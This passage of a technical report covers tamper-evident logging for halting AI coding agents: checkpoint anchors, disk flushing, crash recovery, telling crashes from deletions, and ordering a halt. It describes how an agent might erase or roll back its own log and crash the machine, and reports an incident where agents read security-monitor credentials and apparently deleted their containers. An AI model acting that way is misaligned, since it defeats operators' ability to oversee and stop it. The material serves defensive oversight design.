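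Public witnesses are still at an early stage. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted volunteers around the world hold 15 purpose-built witness devices. One team at Google operates the network, though, so 15 signatures from it are weaker evidence than 15 from unrelated organisations. As of April 2026, Google offered development and staging witnesses on a best-effort basis and was still preparing one for production use. *Certificate Transparency* reports that IPng's production witness was also under construction in June. Its staging witness had handled 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs in load tests, so capacity is evidently not the main obstacle. For now, a company that needs a dependable witness should probably pay an auditor to run one.

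### Four places to send a checkpoint

A witness network is one of several *anchors*, meaning places outside the company that can hold its checkpoints:

| Anchor | Whom a reader must trust | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's mailbox | The auditor, to keep and compare checkpoints | Almost nothing beyond the auditor's fee | Usually seconds |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Low | Usually about a second |
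| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | Low | Seconds in newer logs; up to a day in older certificate logs |
| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not reverse old transactions | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per checkpoint | Seconds to minutes |

An auditor's mailbox can be a useful place to keep checkpoints. The company signs each checkpoint, so the auditor can't forge one, and a reader only has to trust the auditor not to lose or hide it. The customer could also keep a copy in their own mailbox. But an auditor who files the messages without comparing them won't notice a fork.

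A timestamping authority that follows the RFC 3161 standard receives a checkpoint's hash, adds the time and signs both. The signature proves that the checkpoint existed by then, so it protects well against backdating. But it protects poorly against forks, because the authority will stamp any hash, including the roots of both versions of a forked log. Mih likewise distinguishes services that confirm only existence and time from witnesses that also confirm continuity.

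Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain, a shared public ledger that many computers maintain, is the only one of these options that works when two parties in a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. This is true of where the checkpoints are stored, but readers still need to know which account on the blockchain belongs to the company. Otherwise the company can anchor each version under a different account. The researchers therefore have each recorder publish its account details separately. If one account anchors two different checkpoints for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

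The cost depends heavily on the blockchain. The researchers measured the computation each anchor used in 100 transactions on a test network, then multiplied it by assumed prices. With one checkpoint per 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The difference comes entirely from the assumed fees, which were 3,000 times higher on the main network. Both projections assume an ether price of $2,500, and actual costs would vary with the market.

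In the deletion case, the company and its customer already have a contract and can name an auditor in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain in such a relationship. A blockchain makes more sense when the agent might harm strangers, who had no chance to agree to anything beforehand.

### Testing the layers

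The same researchers tested how much each layer of their Agent Flight Recorder adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two, and checked whether the verifier noticed:

| Attack | Hash chain alone | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
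| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

None of the configurations raised a false alarm. The chain scored 90% because it missed one position out of ten, the last event, where a halt would usually be.

The trees revealed this change because the recorder had already saved hashes of the events in each batch of 100. A saved copy of the chain's final hash would also have revealed it, so the main advantage of a tree is its short proofs. An intruder who could also replace the saved hashes would defeat both methods, unless another machine had a copy of them.

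The result for forks is true almost by definition. Two versions with different entries have different roots, so anyone who compares them with an anchored root will see a mismatch. A checkpoint in an auditor's mailbox should work just as well. The researchers tested neither timestamps nor signed checkpoints without a blockchain, so their experiment can't show that a blockchain detects more than either.

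Speed is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Adding trees and blockchain anchoring to the hash chain barely changed the median time of about 48 microseconds per event, because the extra work happens only once per batch. That work, building the tree and signing the blockchain transaction, took about 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the transaction. The workloads were mostly synthetic, and the five real coding runs replayed to check the overhead contained only 38 events in total.

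### The exposure window

The test log divided exactly into batches of 100, so its last event was in a finished batch. A real halt can come partway through a batch, when the entries since the last checkpoint are still unprotected.

For an entry at the start of a batch, the exposure window, or the time it spends without outside protection, is roughly:

exposure window = events per checkpoint × average time between events + time for the outside party to accept the checkpoint

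At one event a second and 100 events per checkpoint, the first part comes to 100 seconds. An entry in the middle of the batch waits about 50 seconds, and the last one hardly waits at all. Smaller batches shorten the window but require more anchors, as the projections of Bindschaedler and colleagues for 100,000 events show:

| Events per checkpoint | Window at one event a second | Cheaper network | Ethereum's main network |
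|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The length of the window also depends on whom the reader distrusts. In the deletion case, the recorder sends each entry to locked storage at once, so the agent has almost no time to alter it. But the company controls the recorder and the signing service, so a customer who distrusts the company must assume the window stays open until a checkpoint reaches someone outside the company.

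Halts are a special problem for checkpoints because a halted agent stops producing entries. The evidence for the halt on 18 November ends at entry 1,391. If the company made a checkpoint every 100 entries, the last one before the halt would have covered the log up to entry 1,300. The remaining 91 evidence entries, and probably the halt itself, would not be covered until the log reached entry 1,400. That might not happen until someone restarted the agent, perhaps days later, and until then the company could rewrite everything after entry 1,300.

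The recorder should therefore make a checkpoint immediately after every halt, whatever the size of the current batch. The root covers the whole log, so one checkpoint protects all the waiting entries. The recorder should make a second checkpoint once the company has confirmed what stopped, which in the example was at 14:20:00. Even on Ethereum's main network, the two checkpoints would cost about $14 at the projected prices.

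The recorder should also make checkpoints at fixed times, even when nothing has happened. If a machine fails before it can report a halt, the outside party will notice the missing checkpoint. Regular checkpoints also help protect the company's privacy. Competitors could infer from an unscheduled checkpoint on a public blockchain that an agent had just been halted, but the extra checkpoint is harder to spot if others go out every few seconds.

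A company can still write a false entry when the checkpoint is immediate, but it has to decide what to write within seconds, before it knows what the customer's records or the model provider's copies will show.

### What a hash cannot bring back

A checkpoint doesn't contain the log. If a storage failure destroyed the company's only copy of the log, or the company refused to hand it over, the customer could prove that the company had signed a log of eight entries, but not what any of them contained. A witness couldn't supply the entries either, because it received only the root.

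The customer needs an outside copy of the entries as well as an outside checkpoint. The company could encrypt the halt record and the entries behind it, and deposit them with the auditor who receives its checkpoints. A different outside party, such as a law firm, should hold the key. The auditor then can't read customers' file names, and the company can't make the record unreadable by losing or withholding the key. The deposit should also contain the inclusion proofs, so a reader can check each entry against the checkpoint without the company's help.

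## Surviving a crash, and telling a crash from a deletion

If the power fails just after the harness halts the coding agent, the log on the machine may end before the halt. Someone who deletes the last few entries can leave the same log, and the hash chain stays valid in both cases. To reduce this ambiguity, the recorder can get each entry onto the disk quickly, and another machine can keep track of how far the log has got.

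### From the recorder to the disk

Suppose entry 1,391 in the deletion case records the request for a 51st deletion, entry 1,392 the refusal and entry 1,393 the halt. The recorder first assembles entry 1,393 in its own memory, often in a buffer with other entries. It then makes a *write* call, which copies the entry into the operating system's memory. The operating system passes the entry to the drive later, perhaps after 30 seconds. The drive may hold the entry in its own cache before storing it permanently.

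What survives depends on how far the entry has got and on what fails:

| Where the entry is | The recorder's program dies | The operating system crashes | The power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder's buffer | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Operating system's memory | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Drive's cache | Survives | Usually survives | Lost, unless the drive has backup power |
| Disk or flash chips | Survives | Survives | Survives |

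A successful write call gets the entry only as far as the second row. A halt that forcibly kills the harness belongs in the first column, so it can destroy the entries that describe it if the harness was still holding them. (A container reset can discard even files that had reached the disk, as happened to some of the July 2026 transcripts.)

### What a flush guarantees

To get an entry to the last row, the recorder calls *fsync*, which makes the operating system send the file's waiting data to the drive and flush the drive's cache. The recorder should treat an entry as durable only after fsync reports success.

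A successful fsync covers less than many programmers assume. According to Despair Labs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025), if a program opens one file twice and writes through both connections, flushing one guarantees nothing about data written through the other. If the main agent's recorder and the child agent's recorder share a file, each has to flush its own entries.

After creating a log file, the recorder should flush both the file and its directory before relying on the file, because the directory stores the file's name. If the recorder starts a new file at midnight and flushes only that file, a power failure can leave the entries on the disk with no file name leading to them.

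Before fsync returns, a crash can also leave an entry half written. Drives store data in blocks called sectors, usually of 512 or 4,096 bytes. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 16*, the hardware often writes a single sector completely or not at all. An entry that spans two sectors lacks this protection, and a crash after only one is written produces a *torn write*. The drive may also store sectors out of order, so the entry for the halt could reach the disk while the entry for the refusal before it does not.

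### Two studies of what goes wrong

Even experienced developers have misjudged how file systems behave in a crash. In *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (2014), Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues recorded the file operations of 11 applications, including databases and version-control programs. They then worked out which states a crash could leave on the disk and tested whether each application could recover from them.

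Pillai and colleagues found 60 vulnerabilities. The consequences included inaccessible data in 25 cases, errors in 17, loss of data the application had guaranteed to keep in 12, and silent damage in 5. Silent damage would be the worst outcome for a log, because the recorder would keep running without reporting it. An application that worked on one file system could also fail on another, so a company should test its recorder on the file system it uses in production.

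Rebello, Patel and colleagues later studied what happens when fsync itself fails (*Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, 2021, expanded from a 2020 paper). They made a drive reject a single write under three Linux file systems (ext4, XFS and Btrfs), then imitated the resulting behaviour under five data-management programs (PostgreSQL, LMDB, LevelDB, SQLite and Redis).

After the failure, all three file systems marked the unsaved data as saved. If a program called fsync again, the second call reported success but wrote nothing. PostgreSQL had been retrying in this way for 20 years. After the false success, it would discard the log entries it needed to rebuild the data.

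None of the five programs handled fsync failures adequately. Redis did not check whether fsync had succeeded. LevelDB, SQLite and PostgreSQL sometimes appeared to work until the operating system dropped its copy of the data from memory, and then returned an old version from the disk. A recorder therefore can't confirm that an entry is on the disk by reading it back, since the data may come from memory.

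PostgreSQL now responds to a failed fsync by deliberately crashing and rebuilding its data from its log. The PostgreSQL Wiki's *Fsync Errors* reports similar changes in the software behind MySQL and MongoDB, and lists further safeguards as still under discussion.

A message in the developers' thread *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)* points out that having the operating system keep the failed data and try again is unlikely to work, because several layers have already retried by the time a program sees the error. Keeping all the unsaved data could also use up the machine's memory.

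The OpenZFS file system had a different problem. When its disks failed, fsync waited for them to come back, possibly forever, instead of returning an error. Despair Labs' 2024 talk *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail, and what happens when it does* describes changes that let the call return an error.

PostgreSQL's remedy works because its log holds a second copy of the data. A halt recorder is writing the log itself, so it should keep its own second copy of each entry in memory until fsync succeeds. If fsync fails or exceeds a time limit, the recorder should write the same entries to a new file on another disk, send them to outside storage and log the failure.

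### How often to flush

The number of entries a crash could destroy is roughly their arrival rate multiplied by the delay before a flush. At 10 entries a second and a 30-second delay, that is about 300 entries.

If the recorder flushes after every entry, a crash can lose only the entry being written, but flushing this often limits its speed. If each flush takes 2 milliseconds, the recorder can save at most 500 entries a second. Saving 20 entries with each flush raises the limit to 10,000 a second.

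| Policy | Entries at risk at 10 a second | Highest rate at 2 ms per flush |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the operating system, with a 30-second delay | About 300 | Not limited by flushing |
| Flush every entry | 1 | 500 a second |
| Flush every 20 entries | Up to 20 | 10,000 a second |

As with checkpoints, a halt can leave the last batch unfilled. The recorder can avoid this by starting a new flush as soon as the previous one ends and including whatever has arrived in the meantime. The batch size then adjusts to the rate of entries, from almost always one at 10 entries a second to about 20 at 10,000 a second.

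In the deletion case, flushing all 188 evidence entries one at a time would take about 0.4 seconds, spread over almost nine minutes. The harness's recorder should therefore flush each entry individually, while the kernel recorder is busier and needs to flush them in batches.

### Recovering the log on restart

After a crash, the recorder has to work out where the sound part of the log ends. This is easier if each entry begins with its length and sequence number and ends with a *checksum*, a short number computed from the rest of the entry. On restart, the recorder should:

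1. Copy the whole file to separate storage before changing anything.
2. Read the length of the next entry, and stop if it is zero, larger than the recorder allows, or runs past the end of the file.
3. Read that many bytes and compute the checksum, and stop if it does not match.
4. Check that the sequence number is one higher than the last, and stop if it is not.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one of the checks fails or the file ends.
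6. Save everything after the last good entry as a separate file, with its hash.
7. Write a restart entry that states what the scan found, and flush it.

The scan stops at the first bad entry because a damaged length makes it impossible to know where the next entry begins. A database can usually discard everything after that point, since it never confirmed those changes to anyone, but a halt log should keep it. If the refusal entry was only partly written but the halt entry after it reached the disk intact, an investigator may be able to find the halt entry by searching the damaged tail by hand.

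Suppose the power failed at 14:10:53, a second after the halt, and left entry 1,392 partly written. A useful restart entry would give the time of the restart, the last good entry (1,391), the reason the scan stopped (a checksum mismatch), the size and hash of the damaged tail, and whatever the hardware reported about the cause. It should also give the flushing policy in force before the crash, so that an investigator can judge how many entries the crash could have destroyed.

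A bad entry far from the end needs a different explanation. If entry 900 fails its checksum and hundreds of entries follow it, the recorder had flushed entry 900 long before the crash. The likely causes are a disk fault and tampering, and the recovery program should raise an alarm instead of cutting the log at that point. (The checksum itself catches only accidents, so the log still needs its hash chain and changing keys.)

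Restarting after a crash can also look like fraud. Suppose the recorder has lost entries 1,392 and 1,393, but outside storage still holds them. If the recorder numbers its restart entry 1,392, two different entries will share that number, and anyone comparing copies will see what looks like a forked log. Before writing the restart entry, the recorder should check the highest entry number in outside storage. It can then fetch the missing entries and mark them as restored, or start a new log that identifies the last good entry of the old one.

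Logs with Merkle trees need similar care. Quipu-Log, a logging program that uses such a tree, stores in each file the position of the file's first entry within the whole log. When the program trims a damaged tail, the surviving entries keep their old positions in the tree.

A crash may also damage the signing or sealing key. When a recorder replaces its key, the operating system may erase the old key from the disk before it has written the new one. A crash between those steps leaves no key, and the recorder has to start a new log with a new key.

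### Records that outlive the main system

Other parts of a machine may record why it stopped. Linux can reserve a region of memory for the kernel's last messages. The messages usually survive a restart that leaves the power on, and the restarted system can read them. They could show that the kernel crashed at 14:10:53, but a power failure would erase them.

Many processors have a *reset-reason register*, which records why the processor restarted, such as a loss of power, a software command, or a watchdog (a timer that restarts a machine that has stopped responding). Some registers keep old values until software clears them, so the startup program should save and then clear the value each time. Servers often also have a management controller, a small separate computer that can run on standby power and keeps its own log of events such as power failures.

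For programs in containers, Kubernetes keeps the exit code, reason and finish time of only the previous run. Deleting the pod (the group of containers the program belonged to) erases this information. A company should copy all these records to outside storage at every restart.

They help establish whether a crash happened, but they don't show which entries existed before it. A real crash also doesn't rule out tampering, because an intruder can delete entries and then crash the machine.

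### Deletion disguised as a crash

A running tag that covers the whole log should reveal missing entries, but a real crash can also leave a tag that doesn't match the log. An investigator who rejected every mismatch would reject logs that nobody had tampered with, so investigators have to accept some damage at the end of a log. An intruder can then delete entries there and make the loss look like crash damage. Blass and Noubir (2017), in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, call this a crash attack and show that earlier logging schemes with changing keys were vulnerable to it.

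Their logging system, SLiC, makes it hard for an intruder to find the end. It assumes that the recorder and a verifier elsewhere share a secret key and a secret seed for generating random-looking numbers. The recorder first fills the log with dummy entries. For each new event, it then:

1. encrypts the event under the current key and adds an authentication code
2. uses the seed to choose a position anywhere in the file
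3. puts the new entry there and moves the entry that was in that position to the end
4. replaces the key and the seed, and erases the old ones

An intruder who takes over after the halt sees a file of encrypted entries in no apparent order. Cutting off the end of the file removes a random mix of old and new entries. The verifier can replay the placement choices from the original seed to work out which events are missing. If the damage is limited to the latest events and the entries they displaced, a crash can explain it. If events from an hour earlier are also missing, someone deleted them.

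With 32,768 dummy entries, the number used in tests, the file in the deletion case would have about 34,000 entries. An intruder who wanted to remove only the halt would have to pick the right one.

In *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019), a desktop computer took 2 seconds to write about a million entries to a plain log and 95 seconds with SLiC. SLiC's rate of about 11,000 entries a second is still far more than the harness needs. Reading the log is the greater inconvenience, because an engineer has to decrypt and reorder the entire file before searching for a single word.

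SLiC also assumes that the intruder sees the log file only once, at the takeover. Avizheh and colleagues describe how an intruder who can watch the file over time would defeat SLiC. For example, a coding agent with permission to read the log could copy it just before making its 51st request. If the agent later gained administrator rights, it could restore the old copy, erase the keys and crash the machine. The old copy is a valid log from a few seconds earlier, so the verifier would report an ordinary crash. This threat is realistic because an agent may run for hours on the machine that holds its log.

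They argue that no verifier can tell a crash from a deletion unless some information about the log's state survives the crash in a form the intruder could not have prepared. Their scheme keeps two keys in a small protected memory that becomes readable only when the intruder takes over. One key changes with every entry, and the other changes at random, on average once every *m* entries. A crash may destroy the fast-changing key but will rarely destroy both. If the intruder cuts the log back to a point before the slow-changing key last changed, the key left in memory will not match the shortened log.

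This took 40 seconds for a million entries, less than half of SLiC's time, and it leaves the entries readable. But it protects short logs poorly. The researchers assumed 500 events a second and a 30-second delay before data reached the disk, so they excused the loss of 15,000 events, while the whole log in the deletion case has only 1,393 entries.

Beyond the number excused, *c*, an intruder who removes a further *ℓ* entries succeeds with a probability of at most:

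(1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1 / (⌊c/m⌋ + 1)

The brackets around c/m mean the result is rounded down. In the tests, both c and m were about 16,400. An intruder who removed 32,800 entries would still have up to an 18% chance of passing the check.

The most important quantity is therefore c, which depends largely on the flushing policy. If the harness left flushing to the operating system, a 30-second delay would put about 10 entries at risk at the agent's usual rate, enough to include the request, the refusal and the halt. If the harness flushes every entry, a genuine crash can destroy only one or so, and a larger loss is suspicious. For a slow log like this one, flushing every entry helps more than either scheme.

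*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) covers recovering lost entries as well as detecting the loss. It proposes a coding scheme that spreads information about each entry over several places in a table. With roughly 12% more storage, the scheme can restore up to about the square root of the number of entries. For a log of 1,393 entries, that would be about 37, more than enough to restore the end of this log.

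### PillarBox and the race to save an alert

*PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2014) instead has the machine repeatedly send its latest entries to a trusted server. It assumes an attacker who controls the network and eventually the whole machine, and aims to secure any alert the machine raises while the break-in is still under way.

Sending each alert once, immediately, is not enough. In a test, an attacking computer placed between a machine and its log server could drop or rewrite messages without either end detecting it.

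PillarBox keeps a buffer with a fixed number of slots. It encrypts each new alert under a fresh key, erases the key, and writes the encrypted alert over the oldest one. At regular intervals it encrypts the whole buffer again and sends it, whether or not anything has happened. Each alert goes out many times before a newer one replaces it, so losing one message does little harm. An eavesdropper can't tell when an alert has occurred, because every transmission is the same size.

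The server checks the sequence numbers and reports a gap if two consecutive buffers have no entries in common. If no buffer arrives for a set time, it reports a transmission failure. The sending interval must be short enough that a normal burst of alerts cannot overwrite entries before they are sent.

For the deletion case, a buffer of 100 entries sent every 10 seconds would be ample. If a new entry arrived every three seconds, each would stay in the buffer for about five minutes and be sent about 30 times. With slots of 1,024 bytes, as in the prototype, sending the buffer would use about 10 kilobytes a second.

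The main uncertainty is whether PillarBox can secure an alert before an intruder shuts the program down. In the test, the attacker had administrator rights and used a single command to kill PillarBox. Using those rights generated an alert, which PillarBox secured in about 4 milliseconds on average, while the kill took about 7. The attacker killed PillarBox before it secured the alert in about 1% of runs, and in just under 4% at one level of processor load. PillarBox could process nearly 100,000 messages a second, so throughput was not a constraint.

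These results cover commands that trigger an alert, and a quieter attack might raise none. The design also trusts the server completely.

Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that PillarBox alone cannot distinguish a broken network from an attacker who blocks its messages. They suggest that when a machine's messages stop arriving, it should be cut off from all other network services until its buffer arrives. This does little harm in a real outage, since the machine has no connection anyway. The rule makes sense for a coding agent, because an agent that blocked its recorder's messages would also lose access to the repository.

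### Acknowledgements, heartbeats and counters

An outside store can return a signed acknowledgement for each entry it has saved. If none arrives, either the entry or the reply may have been lost, so the recorder should resend the entry with the same number. The store can then ignore any duplicate.

A *heartbeat* is a short signed message that the recorder sends at fixed intervals. It should contain the time and the number of the last entry flushed to disk. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the recipient can date a failure to within about 10 seconds. An intruder who takes over the recorder can keep sending heartbeats, but cannot withdraw a number that the recipient has already received.

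Software can also keep a count on the machine itself. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes a tool that stores a counter in its key file and an authentication code for the whole log in a separate file. This makes it possible to detect when someone has shortened only the log. But an intruder with older copies of all three files could restore them together, and the files would still match.

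A hardware counter that can only go up prevents this, because restoring an old log does not restore the old count. Many computers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, which can hold such counters and also count the machine's restarts. Some chips are slow or limit how often a counter can increase, so a recorder that writes often might increase the counter only at halts and at fixed intervals.

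If the recorder flushes each entry to disk before raising the counter, a crash can leave the counter behind the log but not ahead of it. A counter that is ahead therefore means that the log has lost an entry that was already on disk. If the recorder raised the counter first, a genuine crash could also leave the counter ahead. For the same reason, heartbeats should report only flushed entries.

### What missing entries can show

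In the table below, the recorder flushes every entry, immediately sends each one to outside storage, and raises a hardware counter only after a flush. Heartbeats go to a party outside the machine. The conclusions assume that nobody had taken over the recorder before the halt and that the drive carries out flush commands.

| What the investigator finds | What it permits them to conclude |
|---|---|
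| The log ends neatly at 1,391, and there is no outside copy, heartbeat or counter | Nothing about later entries. A crash, a deletion and a recorder that simply stopped all fit |
| Entry 1,392 is torn, and the management controller logged a power failure at that moment | A crash is the likely cause, and it can account for the loss of about one entry. Someone may still have cut the power deliberately |
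| The log ends at 1,391, outside storage holds 1,392, and no heartbeat or counter had reached 1,392 | The refusal is known from the outside copy. A crash before the flush can explain why the local copy is missing |
| The log ends at 1,391, but a heartbeat or the counter had reached 1,393 | Two entries were on the disk and have since gone. An ordinary crash does not explain this; a deletion, a restored backup or a disk fault does |
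| Heartbeats continue until 14:20 and still give 1,391 as the last entry | The recorder kept running but logged no refusal or halt. The cause is not a crash, and the recorder may have missed the events |
| The log and heartbeats stop at 14:10:52, but the chip's restart count has not changed | The machine did not restart. The recorder may have failed, or someone may have killed it or blocked its messages |
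| Entry 1,300 is missing, later entries are present, and the hash chain is broken there | Not a crash at the end of the log. Someone removed the entry, or the disk damaged it |
| Entry 1,300 is missing, but the chain runs unbroken from 1,299 to 1,301 | The recorder probably skipped the entry before sealing the next one. Someone able to recompute the chain could produce the same result, so the investigator should check the tags or an outside checkpoint |

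## Stopping the system and writing the record in the right order

A halt takes several steps, and a machine can fail between any two of them. If the harness kills the coding agent before writing the log entry, a power cut in between leaves no record of the halt in the log. If it waits until the entry is safely stored before killing the agent, a slow log server gives the agent time to delete more files.

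### Five steps

For the halt on 18 November, a program outside the agent's control should:

1. Record the order, with its trigger, scope and time.
2. Stop everything in the scope, by suspending it where possible and ending it where not.
3. Confirm that each part has stopped, and list what is still running.
4. Capture evidence that would otherwise disappear, such as the contents of memory.
5. Close the record with a checkpoint sent to an outside party.

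What a failure destroys depends on when it comes:

| The machine fails | What the record still shows | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order reaches the disk | An agent at work | The reason for the halt, which now looks like a crash |
| Between the order and the stop | An order with no result | Whether anything carried out the order |
| Between the stop and the confirmation | An order, and perhaps some times of effect | Whether every part stopped, and what kept running |
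| During the capture | A confirmed halt | Any memory and temporary files not yet copied |
| Before the checkpoint | The whole record | Outside proof that the operator has not changed it since |

A failure between the order and the stop is the most dangerous, because many machines restart their programs automatically. On startup, the program should look for a stop order with no confirmation and finish that halt before it lets any agent run. If the order never reached the disk, the restarted agent could resume its clean-up.

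The checkpoint in step 5 is the second of two, since the recorder sends the first as soon as it has logged the halt.

### Who writes the confirmation

The agent and its harness should not write the confirmation that the system has stopped. A stopped process can't write anything, so any message it leaves dates from before it stopped and shows at most that it was about to stop. A harness that ends its own run also can't check whether a child agent on another machine is still working. And if an intruder has taken over the harness, they can easily forge a "stopped" entry.

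Each part of the scope needs a check from outside the agent, because an agent that has gone silent may only have lost its network connection. The host that runs the agent's virtual machine can show whether that machine is still running. An engineer can try the credential from another computer and save the repository's refusal.

The tool used to check that a system has stopped may also be compromised. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, its agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July 2026, including sensor credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. If that tool had reported that the agents had stopped, responders would have needed a second source to confirm it.

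### Whether a halt may wait for the log

The number of extra calls an agent makes during a wait is its call rate multiplied by the length of the wait. Suppose an agent makes five tool calls a second. If the log server acknowledges the stop order in 80 milliseconds, the agent makes 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 more calls on average, or a 40% chance of one more. If the server is down and the harness waits for a 10-second timeout, the agent makes 50 more calls, which is as many deletions as the company's rule allows in ten minutes.

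Real agents can be slower. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of one every 12 seconds. At that rate, a 10-second wait would allow about one more action. But actions can come in bursts, and a single action can delete a database.

A halt should therefore never depend on the log server. The harness can write the order to its local disk, which takes 2 milliseconds, or about a hundredth of a call, and send a copy to outside storage at the same time. It should stop the agent when both writes finish or a fixed time limit passes, whichever comes first. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, the agent makes at most half a call more on average. The limit has to cover the local write too, because a flush to a failing disk can hang.

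The outside copy can be sent later. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes the same arrangement under control AU-4, in which the machine keeps its log locally until it can reach the other system, then transfers it. An entry transferred late should show both when it was written and when it was transferred, or it may look backdated.

The harness can also hold all new tool calls while it waits, which removes most of the downside of the delay. But scripts already running will continue, and so will child agents that another harness controls.

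The same applies when a person orders the stop. If an engineer has to type a reason before the stop button works, the agent keeps running while they type. The button should save the engineer's user account and the time, stop the agent, and then ask for the reason.

### When the log fails first

The log may also fail while the agent is working normally. The operator then has to choose whether to let the agent continue without a full record, pause it until the log works again, or stop it.

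NIST's control AU-5 requires an alert to named staff within a set time when logging fails. The organisation then decides whether to overwrite the oldest entries, stop logging, shut the system down or do nothing more. An optional addition calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or reduced operation, unless another log can take over. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows that none of NIST's baselines include this addition, not even the one for high-impact systems. NIST plans versions of its controls for AI agents, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* so far offers only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.

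Existing software offers all three choices:

| Response | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Kubernetes in batch mode drops events when its buffer overflows | Gaps in the record |
| Pause | Kubernetes in "blocking-strict" mode refuses a request it cannot log | Work stops until the log recovers |
| Stop | Linux's panic setting; Windows' option to shut down | An abrupt stop, which an attacker may be able to cause |

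Linux has three settings for handling audit failures, such as a full queue of waiting entries or a shortage of kernel memory. According to *audit_set_failure(3)*, setting 0 makes the kernel skip the entry, report nothing and continue. Setting 1, the default, sends the entry to the kernel's general message log. Setting 2 makes the kernel panic, which brings down the whole machine. *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the tool that controls these settings, suggests that secure environments will probably want setting 2.

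The kernel also counts the entries it loses when the queue overflows. An operator should copy that count into every halt record, because an administrator can reset it with one command. The program that saves the entries has separate settings for a disk that is filling up. ManKier's *auditd.conf* lists eight options, from ignoring the problem to halting the machine.

Windows has an option, off by default, to stop the machine whenever it can't log a security event, usually because the log is full and the settings forbid overwriting. According to *Audit*, Microsoft's documentation for this option, the abrupt stop can damage the operating system, applications or data beyond repair. Windows protects the structure of the file system, but it can't guarantee that every application's files will still be usable. If the stop interrupts a coding agent halfway through changing a database, the database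 could be left in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

Microsoft warns that an attacker could also use the option to shut the machine down by flooding the log with events, such as sign-ins. An agent stuck in a loop of failing commands might do the same by accident. A forced shutdown would also erase whatever was in memory, which could suit an intruder.

Security guides differ on whether a system should shut down when it can't record its audit log. *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure*, an archived US defence guideline, makes an exception only where availability is an overriding concern. Tenable, a security firm, reproduces Linux and Windows benchmarks from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). The stricter level of the Linux benchmark has the machine halt or switch to single-user mode when the log's disk is full, but the Windows benchmark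 recommends leaving the shutdown option disabled.

A company that chooses shutdown also has to test it. Microsoft found that Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 kept running when the disk holding the log was full, because the software treated a full disk and a full log as different events. Microsoft also documented the opposite fault, in which a machine crashed when its log filled up, even though an administrator had set it to archive full logs and keep running.

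It is usually best for an agent to pause until an ordinary action has been logged, because delaying a deletion, for example, does little harm. A halt can't wait. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes a mode that makes each request wait for its log entry, including a request to delete the container group in which an agent is running. If the audit log failed, Kubernetes could refuse the order to stop the agent. A company that uses this mode needs another way to stop it, such as killing its processes directly on the machine.

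In the deletion case, the harness should block new deletions as soon as it can't record them, switch to a second log, and alert an engineer. The agent could continue to read files in the meantime, as long as the second log records those reads. If neither log works after a minute, the harness should halt the agent and leave the rest of the machine running. Each agent should also have its own log quota, so that one agent can't use up the log space the others need.

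### Evidence that disappears on shutdown

Shutting down a machine erases its memory, which may hold unsaved messages from the model, entries not yet recorded, and keys to encrypted files. Deleting a container usually deletes its files. Once temporary credentials expire, nobody can test what they gave access to.

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, also known as RFC 3227, advise administrators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Their example runs in this order:

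1. the processor's registers and cache
2. memory, the list of running processes, network tables and kernel statistics
3. temporary file systems
4. disks
5. relevant logs on other machines
6. the physical set-up and network layout
7. archives

They also warn administrators not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting evidence. This advice conflicts with halting an agent immediately, because an agent that is still deleting files does more damage while someone copies its memory.

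Suspending the agent usually stops it from acting while preserving its memory for an engineer to copy. Linux can freeze a group of processes, and most virtual machine software can pause a whole machine and save its memory to a file. If engineers can't suspend the agent quickly, they should kill it and accept losing its memory.

Brezinski and Killalea also warn that a program may wipe evidence when it detects that someone has disconnected the machine from the network. A frozen program can't do that, so responders should freeze the program before disconnecting the machine. They should collect the evidence with tools from read-only media, because an intruder may have altered the programs on the machine.

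The company should act faster on credentials, since anyone with a copy can use them while the agent is frozen. It should save their identifiers, permissions and expiry times, then revoke them immediately. It should not save the secrets themselves in the halt record.

OpenAI benefited from copying files before removing them. Its agents had stored material in an account on another company's service, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had copied from it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, which helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same incident.

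Other evidence may have been lost by then. OpenAI's table of events shows that agent-created container groups and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The entry doesn't identify who deleted them, though the timing suggests the agents did.

### Clocks

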